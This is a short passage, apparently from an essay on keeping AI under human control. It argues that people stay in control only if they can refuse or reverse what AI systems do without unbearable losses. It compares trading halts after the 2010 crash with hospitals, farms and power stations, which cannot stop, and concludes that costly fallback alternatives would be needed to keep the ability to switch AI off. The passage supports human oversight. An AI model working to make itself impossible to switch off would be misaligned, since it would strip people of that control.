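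People would stay in control if they could refuse or reverse what the systems do without losses they can't bear. After the crash of 2010, regulators could require exchanges to stop trading for a few minutes because the economy can survive that long without a stock market. Hospitals, farms and power stations can't stop for long. If AI systems ran all of them, people would need other ways to run them before they could switch the AI off, and would have to keep paying for those alternatives even in years when the AI worked perfectly.
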